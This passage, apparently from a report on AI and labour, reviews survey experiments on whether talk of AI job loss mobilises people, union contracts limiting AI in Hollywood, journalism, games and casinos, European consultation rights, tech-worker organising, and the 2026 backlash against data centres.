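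Ladreit found that people were less likely to support nationalist policies once they knew that automation had caused the job losses, which suggests that at least some of them had mistakenly blamed foreigners. Correcting the mistake may make organising harder, though. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that promises to protect workers win a candidate less support when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring or immigration. People seem to find it harder to get angry at software than at a foreign competitor, so a group that needs a common opponent might do better to target a company or a named employer.

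### What a politician's message does

Battiston and colleagues also ran the largest experiment on whether talk about AI leads people to act, surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Most respondents knew little about AI, and only 24% knew that language models work by prediction. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The researchers then randomly divided people into four groups. Three groups each read a different fictitious statement by a politician, and the fourth read nothing. The optimistic statement said that AI and automation would create jobs and promised to promote them. The pessimistic statement said that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement described both possibilities and promised both policies. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene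 and whether they themselves would sign one of three Change.org petitions, whose texts matched the three statements.

In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Would sign any petition | Would sign the pessimistic petition | Would sign the optimistic petition |
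|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 | no clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | no clear change | −3.4 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than its results. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition, but the pessimistic one did not. The balanced statement mostly reduced support for the pro-AI petition, which does not hurt displaced workers. Only the optimistic statement reduced support for the petition that matched the promise to protect workers. The drop in willingness to sign was clearest in the United States, at about five points for both the optimistic and balanced statements.

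The result is still discouraging for organisers. A politician who warned of job losses and promised to protect workers persuaded more people that the government should act, but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The exception was people over 65, whose willingness to sign rose by about 7 points. The analysis covered so many subgroups that one could easily show an effect by chance. If the effect is real, some of the people easiest to mobilise over AI and jobs mostly no longer work.

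About 43% of the whole sample, roughly 4,900 people, said they intended to sign the petition, but only about 3%, or 340, did. Part of the gap may be due to the survey's layout, since the polling company allowed the link to the petition only on the final screen. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so nobody knows whether any of the statements changed what people did.

Battiston and colleagues calculate that signing on this scale across the whole US population would still produce 6.8 million signatures. The interwar movements of the unemployed enrolled an even smaller share of the people they spoke for, yet won relief for many who never joined. But their members paid dues, went to meetings and faced the police, which took much more commitment than signing online.

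The effects of the statements on people's policy views did not last, either. They were no longer detectable when the researchers went back to 2,991 of the respondents about two months later. Half of those who answered said they had become politically active on the subject or would do so, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. That is easy to say in a survey, but one would expect a group to begin forming through talk among colleagues, which no experiment with a single message can reproduce.

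In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) analysed survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaces more work than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in the politics of technology. The researchers then ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, in which some respondents read that AI would replace human labour and others that it would create jobs. Those who read that AI would replace labour reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved politically in AI's future.

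These results suggest but do not quite establish that the most obvious message for a movement of displaced workers, that AI is taking our jobs, makes people withdraw. The experiments compared a pessimistic forecast with an optimistic one, so the difference could arise because the first discouraged people or because the second encouraged them. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, which compared each message with none, the pessimistic statement did not change willingness to sign. According to the University of Vienna, where two of the three researchers work, the study did not examine the psychological reasons for the effect. The researchers suggest telling people that democratic choices can still shape what AI does to work. I find this plausible, because a forecast of mass job loss gives people nothing to do, while a union or a campaign can at least ask them to do something.

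Making the danger seem nearer may not increase support for policies to address it. National Affairs reprints the abstract of an experiment that gave people different forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more favourable to a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the forecasts increased worry about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

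### News about one's own job

People respond more when the information concerns their own work. An experiment in Golin and Rauh's 2022 survey shows this, and it remains the best evidence on unions. They asked respondents how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation, then told half of them the average estimate for people in the same kind of occupation, taken from an earlier survey of workers. Suppose a bookkeeper puts her risk at 10% and then learns that the average for her occupation is 65%. Golin and Rauh would count that 55-point difference as very bad news. The same figure would be good news to a colleague who had guessed 80%.

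People who got very bad news, meaning a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate, became 9.3 points more likely to say that they would join a union or stay in one. Milder bad news raised that likelihood by 2.8 points, and good news had no effect. Very bad news also raised the average income tax rate that people preferred by 4 points and roughly doubled the basic income they thought everyone should get. It did not make them more inclined to retrain or change occupation.

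The figure these workers saw was an average of what other workers feared, not an expert forecast. Half believed it came from economists at Oxford and half that it came from people in jobs like theirs, but the difference in wording mattered little. Learning that their colleagues are more frightened than they are may be enough to make a union seem worthwhile to workers, and an organiser can tell them that.

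There are several reasons not to expect a wave of new members. Few people had been as mistaken as the bookkeeper, and on average the news was only 2.4 points worse than respondents' own estimates. People who intend to join a union may also never become members. About two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters they approve of unions, but only about one worker in ten is a member. One reason is that someone who wants a union usually needs a majority of their colleagues to want it too, often against the employer's opposition. Respondents who were out of work could only say whether they would have joined a union in their last job. That is a reasonable question, since few unions would take them now, but it means the experiment did not measure whether unemployed people would organise.

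The same bad news also seems to have made people less likely to vote. For each 100 points by which the figure exceeded their own estimate, respondents became about 5 points more likely to say they would not vote in the next presidential election. This effect is less certain than the one on unions, but it points in the same direction as Granulo and colleagues' result. Lower turnout would weaken displaced workers, because voting is the one source of political power they don't lose with their jobs.

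In a later experiment, *What If You See It?*, Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig (2025) showed workers videos of language models performing the core task that they did most often in their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos increased support for restricting the technology, for example through a tax on automation or regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Golin and Rauh, who gave people a figure for their risk of losing their job, had found more demand for taxes and basic income. Perhaps the figure made people think about their income, while the videos made them think about the technology. Attitudes may also have changed in the years between the two experiments, and nobody has tested both treatments on the same people.

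The distinction matters for the third test because redistribution can help displaced workers without changing how anyone builds or uses AI, while a tax or a rule on automation would directly affect employers and perhaps developers. Jacobs offers a reason why some workers might want a tax or a rule, which is that money alone would not make up for losing their work. The survey asked people what share of their salary they would need, as a guaranteed income for not working, to leave their job. About three-quarters would leave for their full salary or less. One in five refused even 120% of it, and the people who valued their work mainly for its purpose refused most often.

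Most workers in Jacobs's survey would accept compensation, and those who thought AI was likely to take their job would accept a smaller sum. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat (a typical difference between one worker and another), the sum they asked for fell by 2 to 4% of salary. Jacobs cannot say why. One possibility is that they reasoned as the Pacific dockers' leader Harry Bridges did in 1960, and wanted to sell what they had while it was still worth something. If so, employers could settle cheaply with many of the most fearful workers without giving them any say over the technology.

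### People who have already lost their work

None of these experiments recruited people because AI had displaced them. The best evidence on how displaced workers behave politically concerns an earlier technology. Brookings summarises a study by the political scientist Thomas Kurer of workers in routine jobs in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Those who lost or left such jobs tended to support left-wing parties, but they were between 6% and 15% more likely to abstain. Those who kept their jobs while others lost or left theirs were more likely to vote for the populist right. The workers who lost out had views that might have led them to organise, but many of them dropped out of politics. Similarly, the people of Marienthal went on voting for the Social Democrats while their clubs and libraries emptied.

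The workers Kurer studied mostly did routine manual or clerical jobs, whereas AI is displacing people with more education. Such people tend to vote more, so abstention might be less of a problem this time. But many of the people losing out to AI are young, and young people vote less than older people in most countries.

The timing of the surveys is a bigger difficulty. Golin and Rauh questioned people before ChatGPT, Borwein and colleagues a year after it appeared, and Battiston and colleagues in the autumn of 2024, when an AI model could write a press release but could not be trusted to finish a day's work by itself. By late 2026, AI agents can often be trusted to do so, at least in software. Respondents who read in 2024 that AI would destroy jobs were assessing a prediction, but many programmers can now see it being tested in their own work. Jacobs questioned people in the summer of 2026,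 but that survey contains no experiment. Direct experience could make people readier to organise, as the videos in Anelli and colleagues' study suggest, or it could persuade them that resistance is pointless.

Some workers have already reached the second conclusion. *AI is Taking Over the World* (2026), a study based on interviews with 50 American creative workers, has a full title that continues "so I may as Well Just go Along with it". Interviewees in similar jobs had very different ideas of what AI would do to them, depending on how they imagined its future. One would expect more agreement in these occupations than in most, because their fights over AI have been in the news. A shared occupation may be the easiest basis for organising, but it does not guarantee that people see the same threat.

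Surveys also question people one at a time. Respondents don't hear from the others who received the same message, so they are closer to Marx's peasants than to workers in a factory or a weavers' village. A message that fails to move anyone in an experiment might therefore work if a trusted colleague delivered it, and an intention to join a union might disappear if a colleague laughed at it. Brookings mentions one piece of evidence that surroundings matter, more recent research suggesting that exposure to automation can make lower-paid workers less politically active unless they work in a highly unionised environment. The finding is about people at risk, and the unions existed before the machines arrived. Workers in occupations without unions, including many of those most exposed to AI, would have to build them while already facing the threat that discourages political activity.

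## Case reports: contracts, strikes and organising over AI at work

Workers who already had a union when generative AI arrived have won most of the written limits on how American employers use it. Nearly all of them still had jobs at the time, so their agreements show what employed people can get, and how much they ask for on behalf of people who have lost work or never had it.

### Hollywood, 2023 and 2026

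The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. The settlement covered AI as well as wages, health contributions and payments for streamed programmes (DLA Piper, 2023). Under the contract, text that a model produces does not count as a writer's work, so a studio can't have a model draft a script and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must tell writers if material they provide is AI-generated, and can't make writers use AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023, for 118 days. It won its first AI protections, which require a performer's informed consent and payment before a studio uses a digital copy of them.

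Both contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and neither union went on strike. The writers settled after about three weeks of talks, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise, and the actors settled in May. The television station WAND reported that both new contracts last four years instead of the usual three.

The writers kept everything they had won on AI in 2023 but added little. The new clause deals with studios that sell scripts as training data. Under the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026), a studio has to notify the union only if all of these apply:

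- It licenses the scripts to a company it is not affiliated with.
- It receives payment for the licence.
- The licence is for training a generative AI system that the public can buy or use.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including any payment to writers. A studio would not have to give notice under this clause if it trained its own model on the same scripts or let a sister company do so. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, written for members, leaves out the first two conditions, though it warns that the full text prevails. If a studio hid a licence, the union could probably take the studio to arbitration, because this clause, unlike another new clause in the same agreement, contains no exemption from arbitration. But an arbitrator could hardly award writers a share of the money, because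 the studios have promised only to discuss payment.

The union's priority was health insurance. According to the Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, its negotiators accepted the four-year term so that the studios would pay more into the health fund, which had suffered partly because there was less work. The studios will contribute about $280 million more. The union also agreed to less generous terms for writers who earn too little to qualify for cover and stay insured by spending points saved in better years. A writer earning $100,000 a year used to get one point a year, and ten points bought a year of insurance. From January 2027 writers will need to earn $200,000 a year to get a point, and ten points will buy only seven and a half months on the main plan, or a year on a new plan with fewer doctors.

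The old rules were probably unaffordable, since it took earnings of nearly $190,000 a year to cover the average cost of one writer's care. Still, the agreement that preserved the AI rules made life harder for writers who can't find work and gave them less reason to stay in touch with the union.

The actors gained more on AI. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers say they do not intend to use a "synthetic performer", a character generated entirely by AI, in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that a producer who wants to use one has to negotiate with the union, and that disputes can go to arbitration. The wording is vague enough that an arbitrator may have to decide whether saving money counts as value.

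The contract also bars studios from replacing striking performers with digital replicas of them. This may be the more important clause, because it protects the union's power to strike, which it needs to enforce the others. In the earlier strike example, strikers lost all their leverage once AI could do 60% of their work. However, the ban, as TheWrap describes it, covers replicas of real people but not wholly synthetic performers.

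Both Hollywood contracts protect the work as well as the people now doing it. If a studio has to cast a human in a role, someone who leaves drama school in 2028 benefits too. Most writers and actors freelance, and the contracts cover them on each project. But the contracts bind only the companies that signed them. They don't oblige studios to keep making as many films, or apply to a new company that makes its films with AI and has never hired a union member.

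### Politico's two AI tools

The NewsGuild, the main union of American journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president told Axios (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*). Staff at the Philadelphia Inquirer recently approved a three-year contract with AI rules, according to Editor and Publisher (*Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*).

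The best-known test of an AI clause involved the 2024 contract at Politico, a political news company. Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially change people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must have human oversight and meet the newsroom's ethical standards.

In 2024 Politico introduced two AI tools without giving notice. One published live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the home page, and the other wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. No editor checked either. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) quotes the arbitrator's finding that the reports contained "glaring errors". The union filed grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled in its favour on 26 November 2025. After months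 of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and never revive the summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

This is an unusually clear case of organised workers making an employer withdraw AI that it had already introduced. But the ruling came fifteen months after the first grievances, long after the convention had ended. The contract also didn't ban such tools, so Politico might have been able to keep them if it had given notice, bargained and put an editor in charge.

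The arbitrator also relied on the tools' mistakes, writing that AI used in this way "cannot yet rival" human accuracy. The tools dated from 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since. Journalists who object to a more accurate tool will still have their rights to notice, bargaining and oversight, but a weaker argument about quality.

Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the arbitration decision, but that "we do not plan on being left behind" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). Politico's owner, Axel Springer, had licensed its content to OpenAI in December 2023, and the arbitration did not change that deal.

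The union said the Politico unit had more than 270 journalists in December 2025 and more than 225 when it announced the shutdown. It gave no reason for the difference. Resignations, buyouts or layoffs could explain it, and nothing suggests that AI was the cause. But a clause about tools doesn't guarantee a number of jobs or protect freelancers, who are outside the unit.

### Testers and casino workers

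ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft, reached a tentative agreement on AI in 2023 with a union of 376 workers, mostly people who test games. The agreement committed the company to six principles for using AI, according to CODE-CWA, the union's campaign to organise technology workers. The text, quoted by Bloomberg Law, includes phrases such as "treat all people fairly". Principles this broad would be hard to enforce on their own, but Engadget's *Microsoft agrees to union contract terms involving the use of AI* reports that workers have some recourse if Microsoft breaks them.

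The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the parent union, announced that ZeniMax has to tell its workers' union when AI may affect members' work and, if the union asks, bargain over the effects. This is weaker than bargaining over the decision to use AI, because the union can negotiate retraining or severance but may not be able to stop the tool. American labour law often draws the same line, and lets employers make some basic business decisions alone as long as they negotiate about the consequences.

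Axios describes the final contract between ZeniMax QA workers and Microsoft as stronger, saying it requires Microsoft to negotiate before deploying new tools and to use AI to support workers rather than replace them. That may be right, since the parties kept bargaining until 2025. But when Tech Edition's *ZeniMax QA workers secure first-ever U.S. union contract with Microsoft* reported that members had approved the contract, neither side had released detailed final terms.

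The ZeniMax union also negotiated paid holidays and sick leave for contractors, whom most company contracts leave out. Casino workers went further in protecting people who lose their jobs. Bloomberg Law reported that a 2023 agreement would require the casino company Caesars to offer retraining, severance and continued benefits to workers whom new technology affected or put out of work. The workers had leverage because tens of thousands of hotel and casino staff in Las Vegas were days away from striking. A union can therefore bargain for displaced workers, but only before they lose their jobs, and people who apply to Caesars after the jobs have gone would not be covered.

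### How many workers these contracts reach

Unions represented 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2% of wage and salary workers, according to *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions. Coverage was 36.4% in the public sector and 6.8% in the private sector. Axios gives figures of 4.4% for computer occupations and 1.1% for finance, so some of the office workers most exposed to AI are among the least likely to have a contract that could limit its use.

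In survey data that the institute cites, 43% of workers without a union said they would vote for one, which would be about 56 million people. The number of workers with union representation grew by 463,000 in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 120 years to reach them all.

Reports of success come mostly from people with a reason to publicise it. Unions issue press releases about victories, and reporters get many of their examples from union presidents. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, an Economic Policy Institute brief of 30 November 2026, cites limits on surveillance and protection against displacement as proof of what bargaining can do, and asks Congress to make bargaining easier. Hardly anyone announces that a union gave up its demand for an AI clause in return for a pay rise, and breaches that nobody notices go unreported. The NewsGuild's 85 to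 90 contracts can't be turned into a success rate without knowing how many times it tried and failed to get such a clause.

Cases like these can still show what is possible. The Politico case alone proves that a notice clause can force a company to withdraw a product. Finding out whether such clauses save jobs would require comparing similar workplaces with and without them over several years, and most of the clauses are too new for that.

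Organising over AI plausibly matters because the technology does not determine how an employer uses the productivity gains, and a union would have a say in that choice. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, discusses a study in which customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Their employer could have used the gain to raise pay, shorten hours, take on more business or cut staff.

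### Rights to consultation in Germany and Spain

In Germany and Spain, the law gives workers some say over AI, whether or not they could win a strike. Employees in German workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents union members and non-members alike but may not call strikes. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, the employer has also had to pay for an outside expert whenever the council has to assess AI.

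These rights have gaps. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a company could let its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the council's consent, because the company would not see what they did with it. Only about two in five private-sector employees have a council. But German law does more for dismissed workers than most American contracts do. If a company with more than 20 employees plans large job cuts, the council can demand a "social plan", which usually means severance pay. The conciliation committee can impose such a plan, but it can't forbid the cuts.

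Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders requires all employers, not only delivery platforms, to explain to works councils the rules and parameters of any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or dismissal. This right to information is one of the few workplace rights that concern people who have not been hired yet, but the information goes to the council, not the applicant, and the council has no veto.

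Strikes lose force as AI takes over more of the work, but legal rights do not. Testers whose strike would cost the company nothing could still demand an expert and a social plan if they worked in Germany. But people have these rights only as employees of a particular firm, so freelancers have little use for them. A works council at a German insurer can also influence only how the insurer uses a model, not how a developer in California trains it.

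### The people who build the models

Employees of AI companies are much closer to those training decisions, and at least once they have shown considerable power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, who was back within five days. They had no union and didn't need one, because their skills were scarce and Microsoft had offered to hire them all. But they used their power to restore their boss, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on the outcome. Their interests were very different from those of a copywriter who had lost work to the company's products.

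Other campaigns opposed management, with mixed results. After about 20,000 Google employees walked out in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual misconduct, Google stopped forcing staff to take such complaints to private arbitration. Protests that year also helped end Google's involvement in a Pentagon project, but other companies took over the work. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

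In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Within days, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the agreement ruled out both uses, but critics doubted the wording was strong enough.

Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) examines why such victories have been so hard to turn into lasting power. One likely reason is that they produced no contract, so management could withdraw concessions once the protests died down. The campaigns dealt with harassment, war, surveillance and who should run the company, and none made the jobs of people outside the company a central demand.

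Unions inside technology companies are still small. The Alphabet Workers Union, at Google's parent company, is a minority union. Its members join voluntarily and pay dues, but it cannot negotiate a contract for Google's staff as a whole. The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers* (2026) reports that the union's board called on all tech workers to organise after Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (October 2026) says that AI and the work of the immigration agency ICE are giving Silicon Valley staff new reasons to join. A software engineer in another union told Axios of a "large groundswell" among people who had learned that even good engineers can lose their jobs overnight.

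Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces for *The Future of Tech Labor* and found that layoffs can both prompt organising and destroy unions. Several organisers had begun because colleagues were dismissed, and one union used its bargaining power to win better severance during mass layoffs. But another organiser said that a second round of layoffs left people afraid of being on the next list. One union dissolved after the company offered everyone money to leave and most accepted. Others disappeared when buyers acquired their companies and treated the staff as new hires.

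One campaign lost partly because American law barred colleagues abroad from joining the bargaining unit, which let management portray the union as hostile to them. The researchers, most of whom had worked on union campaigns, left out some findings that employers could use against organisers, so the difficulties may be greater than the study suggests.

One interviewee had been a data analyst and now spent the day labelling data for systems meant to automate that work. Hundreds of people in India who did the labelling with the analyst had already lost their jobs because the company decided the AI had learned enough. These workers also help build AI, but they are part of the reserve army of labour even as they train the machine, and they lack the scarcity that protected OpenAI's staff.

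That scarcity may not last for engineers either, now that AI models write much of the code at the companies that build them. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine discuss how tech workers have lost much of the power they had a few years ago, especially because of AI. They think workers can find new sources of power only by fighting at the workplace. A refusal like the one at Google in 2018 puts less pressure on a company if a manager can give the job to AI agents and a few willing engineers. The few people who design the models' training and check the results may gain power for a while because the work depends on them, but they are also the best paid and have the most to lose.

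What technology workers know gives them leverage even if they are easy to replace. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation. Most had already left their companies, though not because AI had taken their jobs. An engineer who loses a job to AI would still know how the company tested its models and which warnings it ignored. The engineer could disclose this without a majority vote, a contract or a job, though doing so can be legally risky.

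## Case reports: unions, elections and parliaments on AI

Workers who have lost their jobs to AI can't strike, but they can still vote and campaign, so politics probably gives them their best chance of changing decisions about AI. In 2026, American voters blocked a good many data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models, mostly because of concerns about water, electricity and pollution. Unions could have added job losses to these objections, but some supported the data centres and others opposed them.

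### Why American unions are divided

Data centres have kept the construction trades in work. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that private spending on non-residential construction other than data centres was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. Over two years it came to more than $133 billion. Electricians and plumbers move from project to project, so they could lose work within months if building paused. In Northern Virginia, a branch of the electricians' union has taken on hundreds of apprentices.

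North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 to train construction workers. In April it announced a labour agreement for a data centre campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reports that union members often defend data centre projects against residents' complaints at packed council meetings, which company executives rarely do.

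The American Federation of Teachers has no construction jobs to protect, but it trains teachers to use AI at a $23 million academy, announced in 2025 and funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a national moratorium on data centres, but she said in the summer that the union did not support a moratorium.

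The disagreement became public in August, when Don Slaiman of the Northern Virginia electricians wrote in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* that unions should jointly oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible. Both were right about their own members, because the same data centre gives an electrician work and houses the computers that may take over a secretary's job. Better information would therefore not end the argument.

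Wright would probably put the electrician and the secretary in the same class, since both would gain from stronger labour law or a more generous welfare state, but that doesn't help anyone trying to get them into the same campaign. Mills Rodrigo blames this split for the reluctance of leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, to side with opponents of data centres. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some union members have also objected to leaders who embrace AI.

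Workers Vanguard's *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), from the American section of the International Communist League, argues that AI matters so much to the United States that the people who build and run data centres could use their position to win control of the technology for workers and communities. These workers do have leverage, because a stoppage would delay companies that are racing one another, though construction workers would lose it once the building was finished. But they would be risking their own jobs for other people's. The Pacific dockers, who were in a similarly strong position in 1960, left even the casual workers beside them out of the bargain.

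A smaller step would be to include displaced workers in the next labour agreement. Construction unions could ask for a payment on each data centre, like the East Coast dockers' royalty on containers, and put it into a fund for people in other trades. This would cost their members little, but they would have to choose it over other gains for themselves.

### A share of the profits

Many workers also own a small part of the AI industry, most of them indirectly through a pension or retirement account. Mills Rodrigo points out that the rising value of AI companies is supporting the stock market, in which more working-class Americans than ever have money, and that union workers' financial futures depend heavily on AI's success.

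Suppose an office worker has $150,000 in a retirement fund, with 30% of it in companies whose value depends on AI. If those shares lost half their value, the worker would lose $22,500. Losing a $60,000 job for a year would cost almost three times as much. Someone who expects AI to take their job therefore has little reason to protect the shares, while an electrician whose job is safe or a retired union member has more. Young people who never got a first job have hardly any savings, so those who have lost most from AI so far tend to have the smallest financial stake in its success.

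Pension funds can also vote at shareholders' meetings. In 2024 the AFL-CIO's investment funds proposed that Apple report on its use of AI. The proposal failed, with a little over a third of votes in favour. Such proposals are one of the few ways workers outside an AI company can question its management, but workers need an already organised fund to make them.

### Who opposes data centres

Levy describes conservative ranchers and farmers allying with left-leaning environmental groups against data centres. Five companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026 and have moved into rural areas to find enough land. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex, the Center for Biological Diversity challenged the permits for the complex's wells. A water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, who ran for the county commission as a Republican,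 says local farmers are worried about their water rights too. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds that Black environmental organisers had been opposing such projects for years.

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Democrats were more often strongly opposed than Republicans, by 56% to 39%, but total opposition did not differ meaningfully by income, education, age or race. Because the opposition draws about equally on rich and poor, it is far from being a class movement.

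In a follow-up survey in April, Gallup asked people for their reasons. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself. Jobs came up mainly among supporters, 55% of whom said that a data centre would bring them. These usually mean jobs for builders and technicians, so the issue that matters most to displaced workers has become an argument for the industry.

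*Workers Vanguard* argues that the opposition is about more than noise and water use, because blocking a local data centre is one of the few practical things people can do against AI. That may be true of the most active campaigners. The gap in opposition between data centres and nuclear plants also suggests that people dislike something about AI companies themselves, but the polls give only weak support for any broader conclusion.

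Payments to residents might weaken the coalition. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, so a rebate of that size would win over only about half of them, and 22% wanted more than a million dollars. The project calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or 4% of the price of a $6 billion data centre. A company that could buy enough local consent this way would still owe nothing to a translator in another state who had lost work to the models running in the data centre.

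### What the opposition has won

The Week's *The data center backlash* reports that at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or cancelled in the first three months of 2026. In June, Monterey Park in California became the first American city to ban data centres permanently, by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). At least 67 other towns had temporary bans.

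Some politicians who supported data centres lost elections. In the small town of Festus, Missouri, voters removed four council members who had backed a $6 billion data centre, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). In Utah, the president of the state senate lost a Republican primary after helping to approve a site covering 62 square miles.

At the midterm elections on 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Opponents of data centres won all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where some towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and others banned them altogether. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across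 the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states but reports much the same result.

Ruddock also lists winners of statewide races who had campaigned against unrestricted data centre building. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine both want a pause. Maine's legislature passed one in the spring, but the outgoing governor vetoed it (MultiState). In Georgia, Democrats took control of the commission that regulates electricity prices for the first time since 1996, after campaigns about the effect of data centres on bills. A network of political committees linked to the AI industry, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on races across the country with little success. Ruddock concedes that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

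Officials had begun to make concessions before the vote. New York's governor ordered a one-year ban on large data centres, and Texas's Republican governor promised to take away a tax break worth more than a billion dollars a year. Legislators introduced over 300 bills on data centres in 41 states in 2026, almost twice as many as the year before, according to the CBPP, a think tank that studies state budgets.

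Residents had advantages that displaced workers mostly lack. Each town was deciding on one building, on a known date, and the officials responsible lived nearby and faced re-election. The people who would hear the noise or pay the higher bills were few enough to meet in one hall, which makes Olson's problem much smaller. Like the relief offices of the 1930s, the council meeting let a crowd confront the people with the power to say yes or no.

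Some attempts to force a vote failed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. In Joplin, also in Missouri, opponents collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed (Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*).

### The moratorium bill

The main attempt to turn local opposition into national policy is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would pause data center construction until federal safeguards are in place. Arria reports that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support it.

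Sanders has connected data centres with displacement more clearly than most of the local campaigns. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report from his Senate office, warned that AI could take both existing jobs and the new ones that might have replaced them, so advising a dismissed factory worker to learn to code would no longer help. It estimated that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade.

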